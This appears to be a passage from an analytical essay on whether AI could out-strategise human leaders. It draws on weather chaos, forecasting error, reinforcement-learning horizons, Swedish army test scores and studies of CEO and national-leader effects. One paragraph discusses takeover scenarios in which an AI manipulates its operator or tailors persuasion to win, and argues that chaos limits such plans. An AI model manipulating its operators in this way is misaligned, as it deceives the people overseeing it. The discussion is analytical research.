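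Some of the gain also came from adjustments that cancelled GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted data to Pangu-Weather, a model with a different design, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then left the starting data alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts by a similar amount. A good fit to the past therefore doesn't show whether the data or the model was wrong. They also tried keeping a change to the data only if it improved both models' forecasts. The gap between the two models' gains shrank from 64% to 10%, so at least some of the corrections probably made the starting data more accurate.

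Real forecasts have not advanced as far. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* that AI weather models do well up to about 15 days but often become unstable in longer runs. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, had more success at long range by giving up detail and training a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. In weeks five and six, it beat the leading physics-based system on several measures.

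So how far ahead a forecaster can see depends on the question. A general planning a campaign two months ahead can't learn whether it will rain on the day of a battle, but may learn whether the season is likely to be wet, which is enough for much of strategy. There is also reason to be cautious about where any ceiling lies, because meteorologists still disagree about the limit of weather forecasting after studying it for half a century with excellent data, and nobody has comparable measurements for politics or business.

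### Steering instead of forecasting

Pinball players don't need to predict twelve bounces. Heninger points out that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the machine. He takes this as evidence that chaos limits skill. Readers who discussed *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the LessWrong copy of his post, drew the opposite conclusion. One of them said that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and are limited more by fatigue than by physics.

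A player who can keep correcting needs only short forecasts. Suppose again that errors double every 1.5 days, and that someone measures a system every three days and pushes it back to within one unit of the desired state. The error never exceeds four units, even over a decade. Without further corrections, a one-unit error would grow to about a million units in 30 days. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds if they adjust their actions every day.

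According to the most detailed reply in the pinball discussion, fast correction, good prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another. For example, the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor would escape within milliseconds, but control systems hold it in place by reacting very fast, without much intelligence. If this is also true of strategy, an AI could do better than a human leader without seeing any further ahead, by noticing changes and responding to them sooner.

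Leaders can also choose plans that don't depend on what they cannot predict. An airline that buys next year's fuel at a fixed price doesn't need to forecast the price of oil. In the same discussion, the commenter describes an agent with two options, one leading into complete chaos and the other to the highest possible reward. The agent can choose the reward without learning anything about the chaos. The post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos proves too much, because it applies just as well to humans. Some people still plan much better than others in the same chaotic world.

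These replies are strong answers to the claim that unpredictability leaves no room for better strategy, but they are weaker for decisions that nobody can correct afterwards. A government can revise a tariff every month but can't take back a declaration of war. Correcting a decision also takes power. A prime minister who sees a crisis coming may be unable to stop it, and strategists have rivals who work against them.

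Chaos rules out one kind of plan in stories about superintelligence. An AI says something to its operator that slightly changes the operator's tone of voice with the next person they meet, and a long chain of events ends in the AI's victory. No intelligence could predict such a chain. AI Impacts extends the point to persuasion. Activity in networks of neurons can become unpredictable in less than a second, so an AI probably couldn't simulate a particular person's brain and test arguments on it until one worked. It would have to rely on general knowledge of how people respond, as human persuaders do, though it could have much more of that knowledge.

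Better decisions can also improve results on average where single outcomes are unpredictable. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples. How much this helps depends on the number of decisions. Someone with a 52% chance of winning each of 1,000 equal and independent bets has about an 89% chance of finishing ahead, but over 11 such bets the chance is only about 55%. A company that sets millions of prices is like the person making 1,000 bets. Bismarck, who made perhaps a dozen decisions of the highest importance, was much closer to the person making 11, and a slightly better strategist in his place might well have had worse results.

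### A chief executive who reads everything

One reply to Barak and Edelman is that an AI could take in far more information than a human leader. When Jeff Bezos ran Amazon, he could perhaps have read 1,000 pages of reports a day if he had done nothing else, and those reports would have been summaries of summaries. An AI chief executive could read the company's raw data, including the record of what each customer looked at. By the reply's estimate, this is about 30 million times as much information in the same time. The AI might notice patterns in customers' behaviour that no summary shows, or opportunities for two departments to cooperate that people miss because nobody knows both in detail.

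Barak and Edelman's human chief executive could ask AI advisers to look for the same patterns. According to the reply, this leaves two possibilities. If the advisers condense their findings into reports, the human decides on the basis of a tiny part of what they found, and the human-led firm is at a disadvantage. If the advisers' analysis already determines the best decision, the human is superfluous and an AI is in effect running the firm.

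Barak and Edelman respond by pointing to how companies choose their leaders. If information processing were the key to leadership, they would expect chief executives to come from the top 0.1% of people on tests such as the Swedish army's. Companies pay chief executives so much that they would presumably hire more intelligent ones if that improved results. But the most intelligent human may read only a few times faster than the average one, and no company has ever been able to hire somebody who reads a million times faster. Evidence about small differences among humans is a poor guide to differences of that size.

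However, the Amazon example supports the critics, because customer records are most useful for short-term questions such as prices, advertising and stock levels. They would have helped less in deciding, in the early 2000s, whether an online shop should start renting out computing power. The reply therefore gives good reason to expect an advantage in management, where a leader makes many connected decisions and soon sees the results, but weaker reason to expect one in rare bets on the distant future.

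### Limits on what anyone can learn from the evidence

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, argues that intelligence has a ceiling. In posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes in Asia Times, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an "optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since little improvement is left once the ball is nearly spherical. He thinks clever people are close to this bound but not at it. Machines will also have faster processing, larger working memory and perfect recall, but he believes humans can get most of these benefits from external tools.

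A simple example shows why some bound of this kind must exist. Suppose a strategist knows only that 10 of 20 comparable surprise attacks succeeded. The best estimate of the success rate is about 50%, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of about 11 percentage points. A genius could not make a better estimate from this record than a competent statistician could. Halving the standard error would take 80 comparable attacks, and there may not have been that many.

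Chollet's bound concerns how well a mind uses its information, while the Amazon reply concerns how much information it has. A chief executive who made perfect use of 1,000 pages could still lose to one who made mediocre use of ten billion. Smith suspects that humans may be near the maximum in some narrow abilities, such as judgement, but he doubts that groups of people with older tools can match AI. Each person can only notice patterns small enough to hold in one mind, and has to put them into words before others can use them. Smith suggests there may be "cloud laws", patterns too complicated for anyone to state but regular enough for a machine to exploit. He compares them to the patterns of human language, which AI systems learned to use although linguists never reduced them to simple rules. It is an open question whether economies or political systems have such laws.

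Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting also depends on the evidence limiting how accurate forecasts can be. They think geopolitical events have a high "irreducible error" and that human forecasters are already close to it. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, in a passage that a reader quotes on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil.

Forecasters often measure error as the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the available evidence makes an event 70% likely, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and one who says 60% has an expected error of 0.22. Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind situations like this, where perfect reasoning from the same evidence would remove less than a twentieth of the second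 forecaster's error.

But the 70% depends on the available evidence as well as the event. Suppose that better evidence would split such events into two equal groups, one 95% likely and the other 45% likely. The average is still 70%, but a forecaster who knew which group each event belonged to would have an expected error of about 0.15, nearly a third less. A commenter in the pinball discussion makes the same point with a coin toss, which is pure chance to a person but may be predictable to a robot that watches the coin with a high-speed camera. Even if human forecasters reason almost perfectly, an AI could still beat them by reading more. Narayanan and Kapoor would be right only if the extra reading contained little relevant information, which is plausible for a close election but less plausible for a coup that people are discussing in a language few foreign analysts read.

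Scott Alexander's argument that the best human is unlikely to be right at the limit counts against the prediction about persuasion. So does the study in which AI systems beat elite debaters, although changing somebody's opinion in a debate is easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

### Learning from rewards that arrive late

Barak and Edelman also think it will be hard to teach a system long-term strategy through reinforcement learning. If the reward comes only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *q* of leading to a dead end, the system gets a reward in only (1 − *q*)^*H* of its attempts. With *q* at 10%, it succeeds in about 35% of attempts at a ten-step task but only about one in 38,000 at a hundred-step task. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go, could play as many games as it needed and return to any position to try another move. Historical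 decisions can't be replayed this way, so nobody can observe what would have happened if, for example, Prussia had waited in the spring of 1866.

The formula is very sensitive to *q*, however. A system that goes wrong on only 1% of steps completes about 37% of its hundred-step tasks, which gives it plenty of successes to learn from. A language model that has already learned from human text makes far fewer errors at the start than a program that begins with random moves. A system also doesn't always have to find the reward by luck. In the pinball discussion, the commenter quotes a 2023 study by Hilton and colleagues, who found that the number of samples needed was the sum of a fixed part, which depends on the task, and a part proportional to the horizon. Under that rule, a horizon ten times as long needs at most ten times as many samples, which is a large increase but far from exponential.

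Since 2022, AI systems have learned to do much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI agents work by themselves, measures how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put this at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Its figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, was about three and a half minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months. At that rate, going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about seven doublings, or a little over two years.

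A task that takes a human a year of work is different from a strategy that takes a year to show results. METR's tasks are mostly software work that a program can score as soon as the agent finishes, so they count as short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense even when they take a human two days. A company may need only a week of analysis to decide to enter a new market, but then five years to learn whether the decision was right. Faster computers shorten the analysis but not the wait, so a developer who wanted to train an AI on the results of real five-year strategies would get the first ones in five years. Until then, developers have to use past cases, simulations, or shorter tasks that they hope require the same skills.

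## Test scores and performance records of leaders

Sweden's army assessed almost every young man in the country for several decades. Economists have since matched the men's scores with their later jobs, so we can check Barak and Edelman's claims about the people who lead companies and governments.

### What the army found

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980. About 90% of the men born each year went through the two-day assessment, most of them at 18, before university could affect the results. Good scores led to better postings, so the men had reason to try. A written test of problem solving and of numerical, verbal, spatial and technical ability gave each man a cognitive score, which the researchers treat as a measure of IQ. Psychologists then interviewed the men with average or better cognitive scores and gave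 them a leadership score based on social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability.

Both scores run from 1 to 9. On the cognitive test, the middle fifth of men get a 5, each step is half an SD, and the top 4%, who are at least 1.75 SDs above average, get a 9. The table gives averages for men working in 2011. Its SD column uses Barak and Edelman's conversion, which treats 5 as average and each point as half an SD.

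| Occupation | Cognitive score | In SDs | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | +0.4 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | +0.6 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | +0.85 | 6.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | +0.6 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | +0.7 | 6.6 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | +0.9 | 6.5 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | +1.2 | 6.5 |

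If information processing were decisive, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, which starts about 3 SDs above the average. The mean for heads of large Swedish firms is less than 1 SD above the average.

The army's scale stops at 9, which converts to +2 SDs, so it could not have recorded an average of +3 even for a profession made up entirely of people from the top 0.1%. But the leaders in the table score so far below 9 that this hardly matters. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied 1.3 million men from the same records, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. Only 17% of the men who ran large firms, with assets above about 1.3 billion dollars, had the top cognitive score. At least 83% of them were therefore outside the top 4%, let alone the top 0.1%, so Barak and Edelman are right about the fact.

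The heads of large firms stood out more in character than in cognitive ability. The median one was above 83% of all men in cognitive ability, 92% in the psychologists' rating of character, and 74% in height. Adams and colleagues calculated how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of becoming a chief executive. Character counted for 58%, cognitive ability for 31% and height for 12%, which makes a centimetre of height worth about 0.9 IQ points. On this weighting, the median head of a large firm was above 95% of men, but more than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits. About 18,000 of them were in management careers, including 3,610 who ran smaller companies, so most of these 18,000 must have been interested in business. Company founders scored slightly lower than chief executives of firms that no family controlled.

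The comparison with doctors is less informative than it looks. Medical schools choose students largely by their marks, which correlate with test scores, while boards don't set an exam for chief executives. Doctors would therefore score higher even if an extra point of intelligence improved performance equally in both jobs.

### A model in which intelligence never stops helping

Barak and Edelman infer from leaders' modest test scores that extra processing power soon stops improving leadership. This doesn't follow if leadership also depends on many other qualities, because selecting people for a mixture of qualities does not select those who are highest in any one of them.

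Suppose that leadership skill, *L*, depends on intelligence, *I*, and on everything else that makes someone a good leader, *R*:

*L* = 0.28 × *I* + 0.96 × *R*

All three are in SDs, and *I* and *R* are independent, so 0.28 is the correlation between intelligence and leadership skill. The 0.96 gives *L* an SD of 1. Each extra SD of intelligence adds 0.28 SDs of leadership skill, however much intelligence the person already has.

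The 0.28 is close to what psychologists have measured. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples and found an average correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for the narrow range of intelligence in many samples. The correlation was about the same whether studies measured leadership objectively or by people's impressions.

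In this model, a leader 3 SDs above average in leadership skill is expected to be only 0.28 × 3 = 0.84 SDs above average in intelligence, almost exactly the figure for heads of large Swedish firms. Among 1.3 million men, about 1,750 would be more than 3 SDs above average in leadership skill, and only about 20 of those would also be in the top 0.1% for intelligence. A company that insisted on an intelligence score in the top 0.1% would have to reject nearly all the best candidates. This is also a reply to Barak and Edelman's point that firms paying so much would surely hire cleverer people if cleverness helped.

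The model also predicts the spread of such leaders' scores. Adams and colleagues provide the observed figures for heads of large firms.

| Cognitive score | All men | Heads of large firms | Model, leaders at +3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 75% | 31% | 46% |
| 7 | 13% | 31% | 20% |
| 8 | 8% | 21% | 16% |
| 9 | 4% | 17% | 17% |

The model correctly predicts the number of heads of large firms at the top score but overestimates it at lower scores. Perhaps a low score rules people out early, for example because they don't get the degree that leads to a first management job. Men with a score of 7 are 2.4 times as common among heads of large firms as among all men. The ratio is 2.6 at a score of 8 and 4.3 at 9. If intelligence stopped mattering above a score of 7, the three ratios would be about equal. However, there were only about 150 heads of large firms, so the ratio at 9 is based on about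 25 men.

The Swedish scores are compatible with returns to intelligence that never diminish, but they count against the idea that intelligence alone would produce a superhuman leader. With a correlation of 0.28, someone average in everything else would need to be about 21 SDs above average in intelligence (6 / 0.28) to equal a leader at +6 SDs. That corresponds to an IQ of over 400, though scores that high aren't meaningful. If the true correlation is 0.4 because studies measure leadership badly, the required intelligence falls to 15 SDs above average.

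The intelligence an AI would need depends even more on *R*. An AI that was 3 SDs above the average in everything else would need about 11 SDs of intelligence, and one that was 6 SDs above would need less than 1. It therefore matters what *R* contains. Some of it is probably persistence, emotional stability and skill with people, which an AI might have in abundance. Some of it is luck and knowing the right people early in life, which Adams and colleagues suggest may explain why so few men with excellent scores reach the top. Nobody can build those into an AI, although one that many companies already use would have good connections of another kind.

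The model also explains why comparisons among top leaders show so little about the effect of intelligence. If two leaders are both at +3, but one is 2 SDs above average in intelligence and the other is average, the second must be stronger in everything else, at 3.1 SDs instead of 2.5. A researcher who compared only these two would find that intelligence made no difference, although it contributed to the first leader's success.

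### Whether very intelligent leaders do worse

Some psychologists think returns to intelligence eventually become negative. Dean Simonton proposed in 1985 that a leader needs to be cleverer than most of the group but not so clever that the group can't follow. Let *x* be the leader's intelligence in SDs above the group's average, and Φ(*x*), as before, the share of people below that point. Simonton assumed that people understand a leader who is cleverer than they are by up to 1 SD, which gives a share of Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x* − 1). The people who are cleverer than the leader, a share of 1 − Φ(*x*), are potential critics. The leader's influence is the first share minus the second:

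2Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x* − 1) − 1

This is greatest at *x* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2 SDs above the group's average.

Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested the prediction on middle managers, mostly from multinational companies. The managers took a 12-minute intelligence test. About eight people per manager, made up of subordinates, colleagues and a boss, rated how often the manager did things such as inspiring staff, setting out a strategy or helping people reach their goals. Antonakis and colleagues estimated that the typical subordinate had an IQ of about 106, so they expected ratings to peak for managers with an IQ of about 124. The ratings peaked at about 120 and fell beyond it, a pattern that was statistically significant for eight of the ten styles of behaviour that people associate with good leaders.

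Only 171 managers had complete data. Their scores were roughly bell-shaped around an IQ of 111, so fewer than 40 can have scored above the peak. The ratings also measure how leaders come across, not how well their decisions turn out. Antonakis and colleagues make this point themselves, citing Simonton's research on American presidents. The more brilliant presidents seem to have done better in office, but they won their elections by the narrowest margins. Antonakis and colleagues also cite an earlier psychologist's view that crowds would rather be governed badly by people they can understand.

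The peak exists only because Simonton assumed that clever leaders don't simplify what they say, or that people think less of them if they do. If everyone below the leader could understand them, the middle term in the formula would disappear and influence would keep rising with intelligence, though more and more slowly. A language model can already explain the same plan differently to a lawyer and a child, so the assumption seems less likely to hold for an AI than for a middle manager. An AI that advised a human leader in private wouldn't have to win over the staff.

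Researchers disagree about whether the benefit of intelligence levels off. Keuschnigg and colleagues reported in 2023 that test scores stop rising with pay among the highest earners. Brown, Wai and Chabris looked in 2021 for a threshold beyond which more ability stops helping people in life, and argued that there isn't one. Adams and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between chief executives' scores and the logarithm of their pay. The line still fitted well when they split the men with the top cognitive score into four groups, each about 1% of the population.

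The first finding need not conflict with the other two. If pay rose steadily with test scores, but one man in a thousand also got an enormous windfall unrelated to ability, the very highest earners would mostly be men with windfalls, and their average score would be ordinary. Each extra point on the test would still raise pay by the same amount. Scores can therefore level off among top earners even when ability keeps raising pay. To find out whether ability stops helping, researchers have to start with people of high ability and look at their outcomes, as Brown and colleagues did.

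Pay is also an imperfect measure of leadership. Traits explain only about 9% of the variation in chief executives' pay and about 7% of the variation in the size of the firms they run.

### Bell curves and long tails

Army tests assess people before they have led anything. People's later achievements often follow a quite different pattern, with many modest results and a few enormous ones. The management scholars O'Boyle and Aguinis argued in 2012 that individual performance usually follows a power law, in which extreme results are far more common than on a bell curve.

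What a human record means depends on how the skill is distributed. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and an SD of 15, the best of a million people will typically score about 171 and the best of a billion about 190, which is only 11% more. If they follow a power law in which the share of people who achieve more than *y* is 1/*y*², the best of a million will typically achieve about 1,000 and the best of a billion about 32,000. If strategic skill were distributed like that, the best leader so far would be no guide to how good the next record-holder could be, and there would probably be a lot of room to do better.

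In 2014, Beck and colleagues replied that the long tails depend largely on how researchers measure performance. Studying only people who are already at the top can make a bell curve look like a long tail. If skill followed a perfect bell curve and researchers kept only people more than 2 SDs above the average, 73% of them would be within half an SD of the cut-off, 21% in the next half SD, and 6% beyond that. Counting rare successes such as prizes or championships has a similar effect, since most people have none.

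Results that build on earlier results also have long tails, even when everyone is equally skilled. Imagine a thousand equally well-run firms that each grow by 30% or shrink by 20% every year, with even odds. After 30 years, the typical firm would be 1.8 times its original size, while the luckiest would be around a hundred times its original size and its chief executive would probably be famous. A chief executive whose skill added two percentage points to annual growth would leave the firm about 1.8 times as large as it would otherwise have been. That is a great achievement, but nobody could detect it from the firms' final sizes.

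In Sweden, the median head of a large firm earned more than 99.9% of men, though 5% of men had a better combination of measured traits. Heads of large firms earned about 12 times as much as men outside the high-skill professions, and nearly 10 times as much after Adams and colleagues allowed for differences in traits. One explanation they discuss is that larger firms hire slightly more able people because a small improvement in a huge company is worth a lot of money. In that case, extreme differences in pay need not reflect equally extreme differences in talent.

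Beck and colleagues' objection is a good reason not to infer a long tail of skill from a long tail of results, but it doesn't show that skill follows a bell curve. The army's test can't settle this because, like an IQ test, it is scaled so that scores follow a bell curve. Better evidence would come from a task that many people do under the same conditions, with little luck and results measured in a natural unit. Some games nearly meet these conditions, but running a country doesn't.

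### Beyond the range of the scores

About 52,000 of the 1.3 million men in Adams and colleagues' sample had a cognitive score of 9. They must include some of the most intelligent people in Sweden, but the published scale gives them all the same score. Adams and colleagues could separate the top 1% by using more detailed results, which extends the evidence to about 2.3 SDs above the average. The best of a hundred billion people would typically be near 6.7 SDs above it.

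A relation that looks straight up to this point can still have a ceiling further on. Suppose that the contribution of intelligence to leadership is not 0.28 × *I* but

2.8 × (1 − e^(−*I*/10))

Intelligence 2 SDs above average adds 0.56 SDs of leadership skill on the straight line and 0.51 on the curve. But the curve never rises above 2.8 SDs. If it were the true relation, no amount of intelligence would bring an otherwise average person up to the leaders at +3 SDs. On the straight line, that person would pass +6 SDs of leadership skill at about 21 SDs of intelligence.

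Telling the two apart with human data would be very hard. The bend in the curve would explain only about 0.04% of the variation in leadership skill between people, so a study would need roughly 20,000 leaders to have a good chance of detecting it, even with a perfect measure of leadership. Researchers would also have to know the right scale for leadership, since a line that is straight on one scale can bend on another. For example, a straight line for the logarithm of pay is a steeply rising curve in kronor.

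The correlation might not carry over to an AI. People with high scores also tend to have had good schooling and healthy childhoods, and if some of their advantage as leaders comes from those, an AI would not gain that part by becoming more intelligent. On the other hand, we can't tell from the Swedish records how much it would help to go without sleep, remember every document or read a million times faster.

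The relationship between test scores and leadership skill can't stay linear forever. Suppose adults read about 240 words a minute with an SD of 50, and each SD of reading speed added 0.1 SDs of leadership skill. A system that read a million words a minute would be about 20,000 SDs above average in reading and 2,000 SDs above average in leadership, which is absurd. The benefit of reading faster must level off somewhere between the fastest human reader and the machine. Nobody can tell from the test scores of Swedish conscripts whether that happens just above the human range or far beyond it.

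## Studies of how much one leader changes the outcome

Test scores help predict who will end up in charge, but they don't measure how much the choice of leader matters. Researchers estimate this in two ways. Some collect results from many organisations over many years and attribute shares of the variation to the year, the industry, the organisation and the leader. Others look for cases in which a leader was lost by chance, such as in a plane crash, and compare results before and after.

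Both methods compare leaders with other people who have held similar jobs. If every company had an equally good chief executive, the measured leader effect would be zero, even though replacing any of them with a randomly chosen person would badly hurt the company. A small leader effect therefore doesn't show that leadership is unimportant, or that leaders are close to the limit of what is possible.

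### Dividing up differences in profit

Suppose companies' return on assets (profit as a share of everything the company owns) averages 4% across all years, and one retailer earned 9% last year. The average last year was 5% for all companies and 6% for retailers. This retailer usually earns a point more than its competitors, and under its current chief executive it has averaged a further point above that. The year, the industry, the company and the chief executive each account for one of the five extra points, and the last is unexplained. Researchers repeat this for thousands of results and calculate how much of the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) comes from each source.

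Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?*, did this for 18,467 yearly results from 1,015 American companies.

| Source of differences in return on assets | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 5.4% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Industry | 16.1% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Company | 47.9% | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Chief executive | 7.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| Unexplained | 22.9% | 46.4% | 46.7% |

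They also used a multilevel model, which directly estimates how much chief executives differ within companies and how much companies differ within industries. The chief executives' estimated share was 13.8%, 17.8% and 22.9% in the three periods. Hambrick and Quigley (2014) refined the standard method in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* and got a much larger effect than it usually gives, so the estimates depend heavily on the method.

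Differences between companies also grew, with the SD of return on assets in a typical year rising from about 3.7 points to 11.6. A chief executive one SD above the average therefore went with a return about 1 point higher in the first period (√0.078 × 3.7) and about 4.6 points higher in the last (√0.157 × 11.6), where the square root converts the chief executive's share of variance into SDs. Quigley and Hambrick suggest that shareholders began to demand bolder action, markets changed faster, and companies gained more options, such as moving production abroad. If they are right, the returns to strategic skill rise when leaders have more choices.

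### Luck that looks like leadership

A company may do well throughout a chief executive's four-year tenure by chance. Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, tested how much this matters by replacing companies' real profits with random numbers, which no chief executive could have influenced. Everything else stayed the same, including who ran each company and when. Under the standard calculation, chief executives still appeared to account for an average of 13.3% of the variation in the random numbers, compared with 17.7% for the real profits. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% could clearly be distinguished from chance.

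Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the test and got 18.0% with real profits and 11.0% with random ones. Random profits give a figure above zero because each extra average that the calculation fits matches a little of the noise. The expected share for random data is the number of extra averages divided by the number of results. Their sample had 3,627 chief executives in 1,399 companies and 20,348 yearly results, so the expected share is (3,627 − 1,399) / 20,348, or 10.9%.

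Adjusted R², the standard correction for this, reduced the share for random profits to zero and the share for real profits to 13.0%. Subtracting the full 11 points, as Fitza's argument suggests, removes too much, because real profits are not entirely noise. The multilevel model also handled the test well, with 21.8% for real profits and 0.1% for random ones.

However, this answers Fitza only if luck starts afresh every year, and luck can last for a chief executive's whole term. Quigley and Graffin give the example of Mary Barra, who inherited a recall over faulty ignition switches when she became head of General Motors. They expect such good and bad luck to cancel out over a large number of chief executives. It does cancel out in the average, but it still adds to the differences between chief executives, which are what the leader effect measures. If skill gave chief executives' results an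 SD of 3 points and lasting luck independently added an SD of 4, the results would have an SD of 5 (3² + 4² = 5²) and nearly three times the variance that skill alone would produce. In *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017), Fitza replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of chief executives is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method researchers use.

### Reshuffling the leaders

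In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) devised a test of whether leaders matter that allows for luck that persists from year to year. They keep each organisation's results in their real order but shuffle the order of its leaders, leaving the length of each leader's term unchanged. Suppose a company earned 8, 8 and 3 in three years, with Anna in charge for the first two and Ben for the third. Anna's and Ben's averages fit the results perfectly. If Ben had led for the first year and Anna for the next two, their averages would account for only a quarter of the variance. In a single company this could easily be a coincidence, but if leaders matter, the real order should fit better than the shuffled ones across hundreds of organisations. If the results reflect only trends and runs of luck that have nothing to do with leaders, the real and shuffled orders should fit equally well.

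The table gives some of their results. The last column is the proportion of shuffled versions that fit better than the real one, so a low number is evidence that leaders matter.

| Leaders | Outcome | Fit with real terms | Average fit with shuffled terms | Shuffles that fit better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders | Economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| Those in lasting autocracies | Economic growth | 17.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% |
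| Those in lasting democracies | Economic growth | 38.9% | 39.1% | 50.6% |
| Mayors of large US cities | Employment | 60.8% | 60.6% | 42.9% |
| US chief executives | Return on assets | 13.6% | 14.7% | 41.1% |
| Professional basketball coaches | Games won | 41.5% | 31.5% | Under 0.1% |

The results for mayors show why the test is necessary. Mayors "explained" 61% of the differences in employment, but imaginary terms of office explained just as much, so the figure is not evidence that mayors mattered. For chief executives, Berry and Fowler tested nine outcomes and found a statistically significant effect on only one, the amount of cash the company held. If chief executives affected none of the nine outcomes and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 37%.

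Berry and Fowler estimate that national leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries, but this figure is not comparable with Quigley and Hambrick's shares. Berry and Fowler's simulations count an effect as 10% of the variation when the standard deviation of leader effects is one-ninth that of the noise, which is only about 1% of the variance. On the same conversion, their 24% is about 9% of the variance. The conversion also makes their result for companies more striking, because their test almost always detects effects of about 10% of the variance, and Quigley and Hambrick's estimates for recent decades are well above that.

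The two pairs may disagree partly because they measured different things. Berry and Fowler say they code outcomes as growth from the previous year, while Quigley and Hambrick use the level of profitability. A chief executive who raised profits in the first year and kept them high would have one good year by the first measure and a whole term of good years by the second. The reshuffling test also gives no information about leaders who serve terms of equal length, because swapping them doesn't change the result.

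Berry and Fowler suggest that the result, if it is right, could mean that chief executives don't matter, or that companies hire so well that most chief executives perform about equally. They found something similar among American football coaches, who hardly differ in how often their teams pass the ball instead of running with it. All the coaches may be close to the best mix, or they may all follow the same rule of thumb. If a whole profession makes the same mistake, comparing its members won't reveal it, and an outsider such as an AI could gain a lot by avoiding it.

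### When a chief executive dies or falls ill

Boards usually replace chief executives when something is going wrong, so a change in results after an ordinary replacement may have little to do with the new person. Sudden deaths mostly avoid this problem. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (*Good and Bad CEOs*, 2024) identified 152 sudden deaths of chief executives of American public companies between 1980 and 2012, and compared each company's share price movement with what they would otherwise have expected.

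Share prices fell by an average of 1.02% over four days, which is not statistically significant. But individual prices moved up or down by about 3.6 percentage points more than usual. In a tenth of cases the shares fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11%. Shareholders lost an average of 5.9% when a young founder died and gained 7.0% when an old one did. Shares in small companies fell by 6.7% on average, perhaps because a chief executive controls more of what happens in them.

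Later events mostly supported shareholders' judgments of how much these people mattered. Among the third of companies whose shares did worst, profitability then fell, and over three years they failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies. Among the third whose shares did best, profitability rose and they failed 5.7 points less often. Jenter and colleagues, like some earlier researchers, found no change in average performance after sudden deaths, but they show that this is because large gains and losses cancel out.

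The gain or loss in these cases is the difference between one chief executive and the next. Many companies evidently had a leader who was worse than an available replacement, so they could have gained a lot without finding anyone exceptional.

Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched the chief executives of 12,753 Danish firms to hospital records to study the effect of their absence. A ten-day hospital stay lowered the firm's operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. A hospital stay understates the time away from work, since employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who weren't in hospital. When other senior managers were in hospital, the effect was about half as large.

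Poor company results could make a chief executive ill through stress, so Bennedsen and colleagues repeated the analysis with illnesses that doctors don't connect to stress and found similar effects. In an earlier working paper, *Do CEOs Matter?* (2010), they found that profits fell after chief executives or their close relatives died, but not after board members died.

These firms were mostly small or medium-sized, so the results may not apply to a company with thousands of managers. More importantly, the hospital study compares having a chief executive with not having one for a few weeks, so it doesn't show how much a better chief executive would improve a firm's results. The Danish result is stronger evidence for an AI's advantage in being available all the time than for any advantage in judgement.

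### When a president or a king dies

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, applied the same idea to countries. Of 1,108 national leaders between 1945 and 2000, 105 died in office. Jones and Olken excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because political or economic trouble may lead to assassination. They had suitable growth data for 57 of the deaths from illness or accident.

Growth changes from year to year whoever is in charge, so the question is whether it changes by more than usual after a death. If yearly growth has an SD of σ and the researcher compares the *T* years before a death with the *T* years after it, chance alone gives the change a variance of 2σ²/*T*. If leaders differ in quality, and one SD of quality adds θ to growth, the variance becomes

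2σ²/*T* + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

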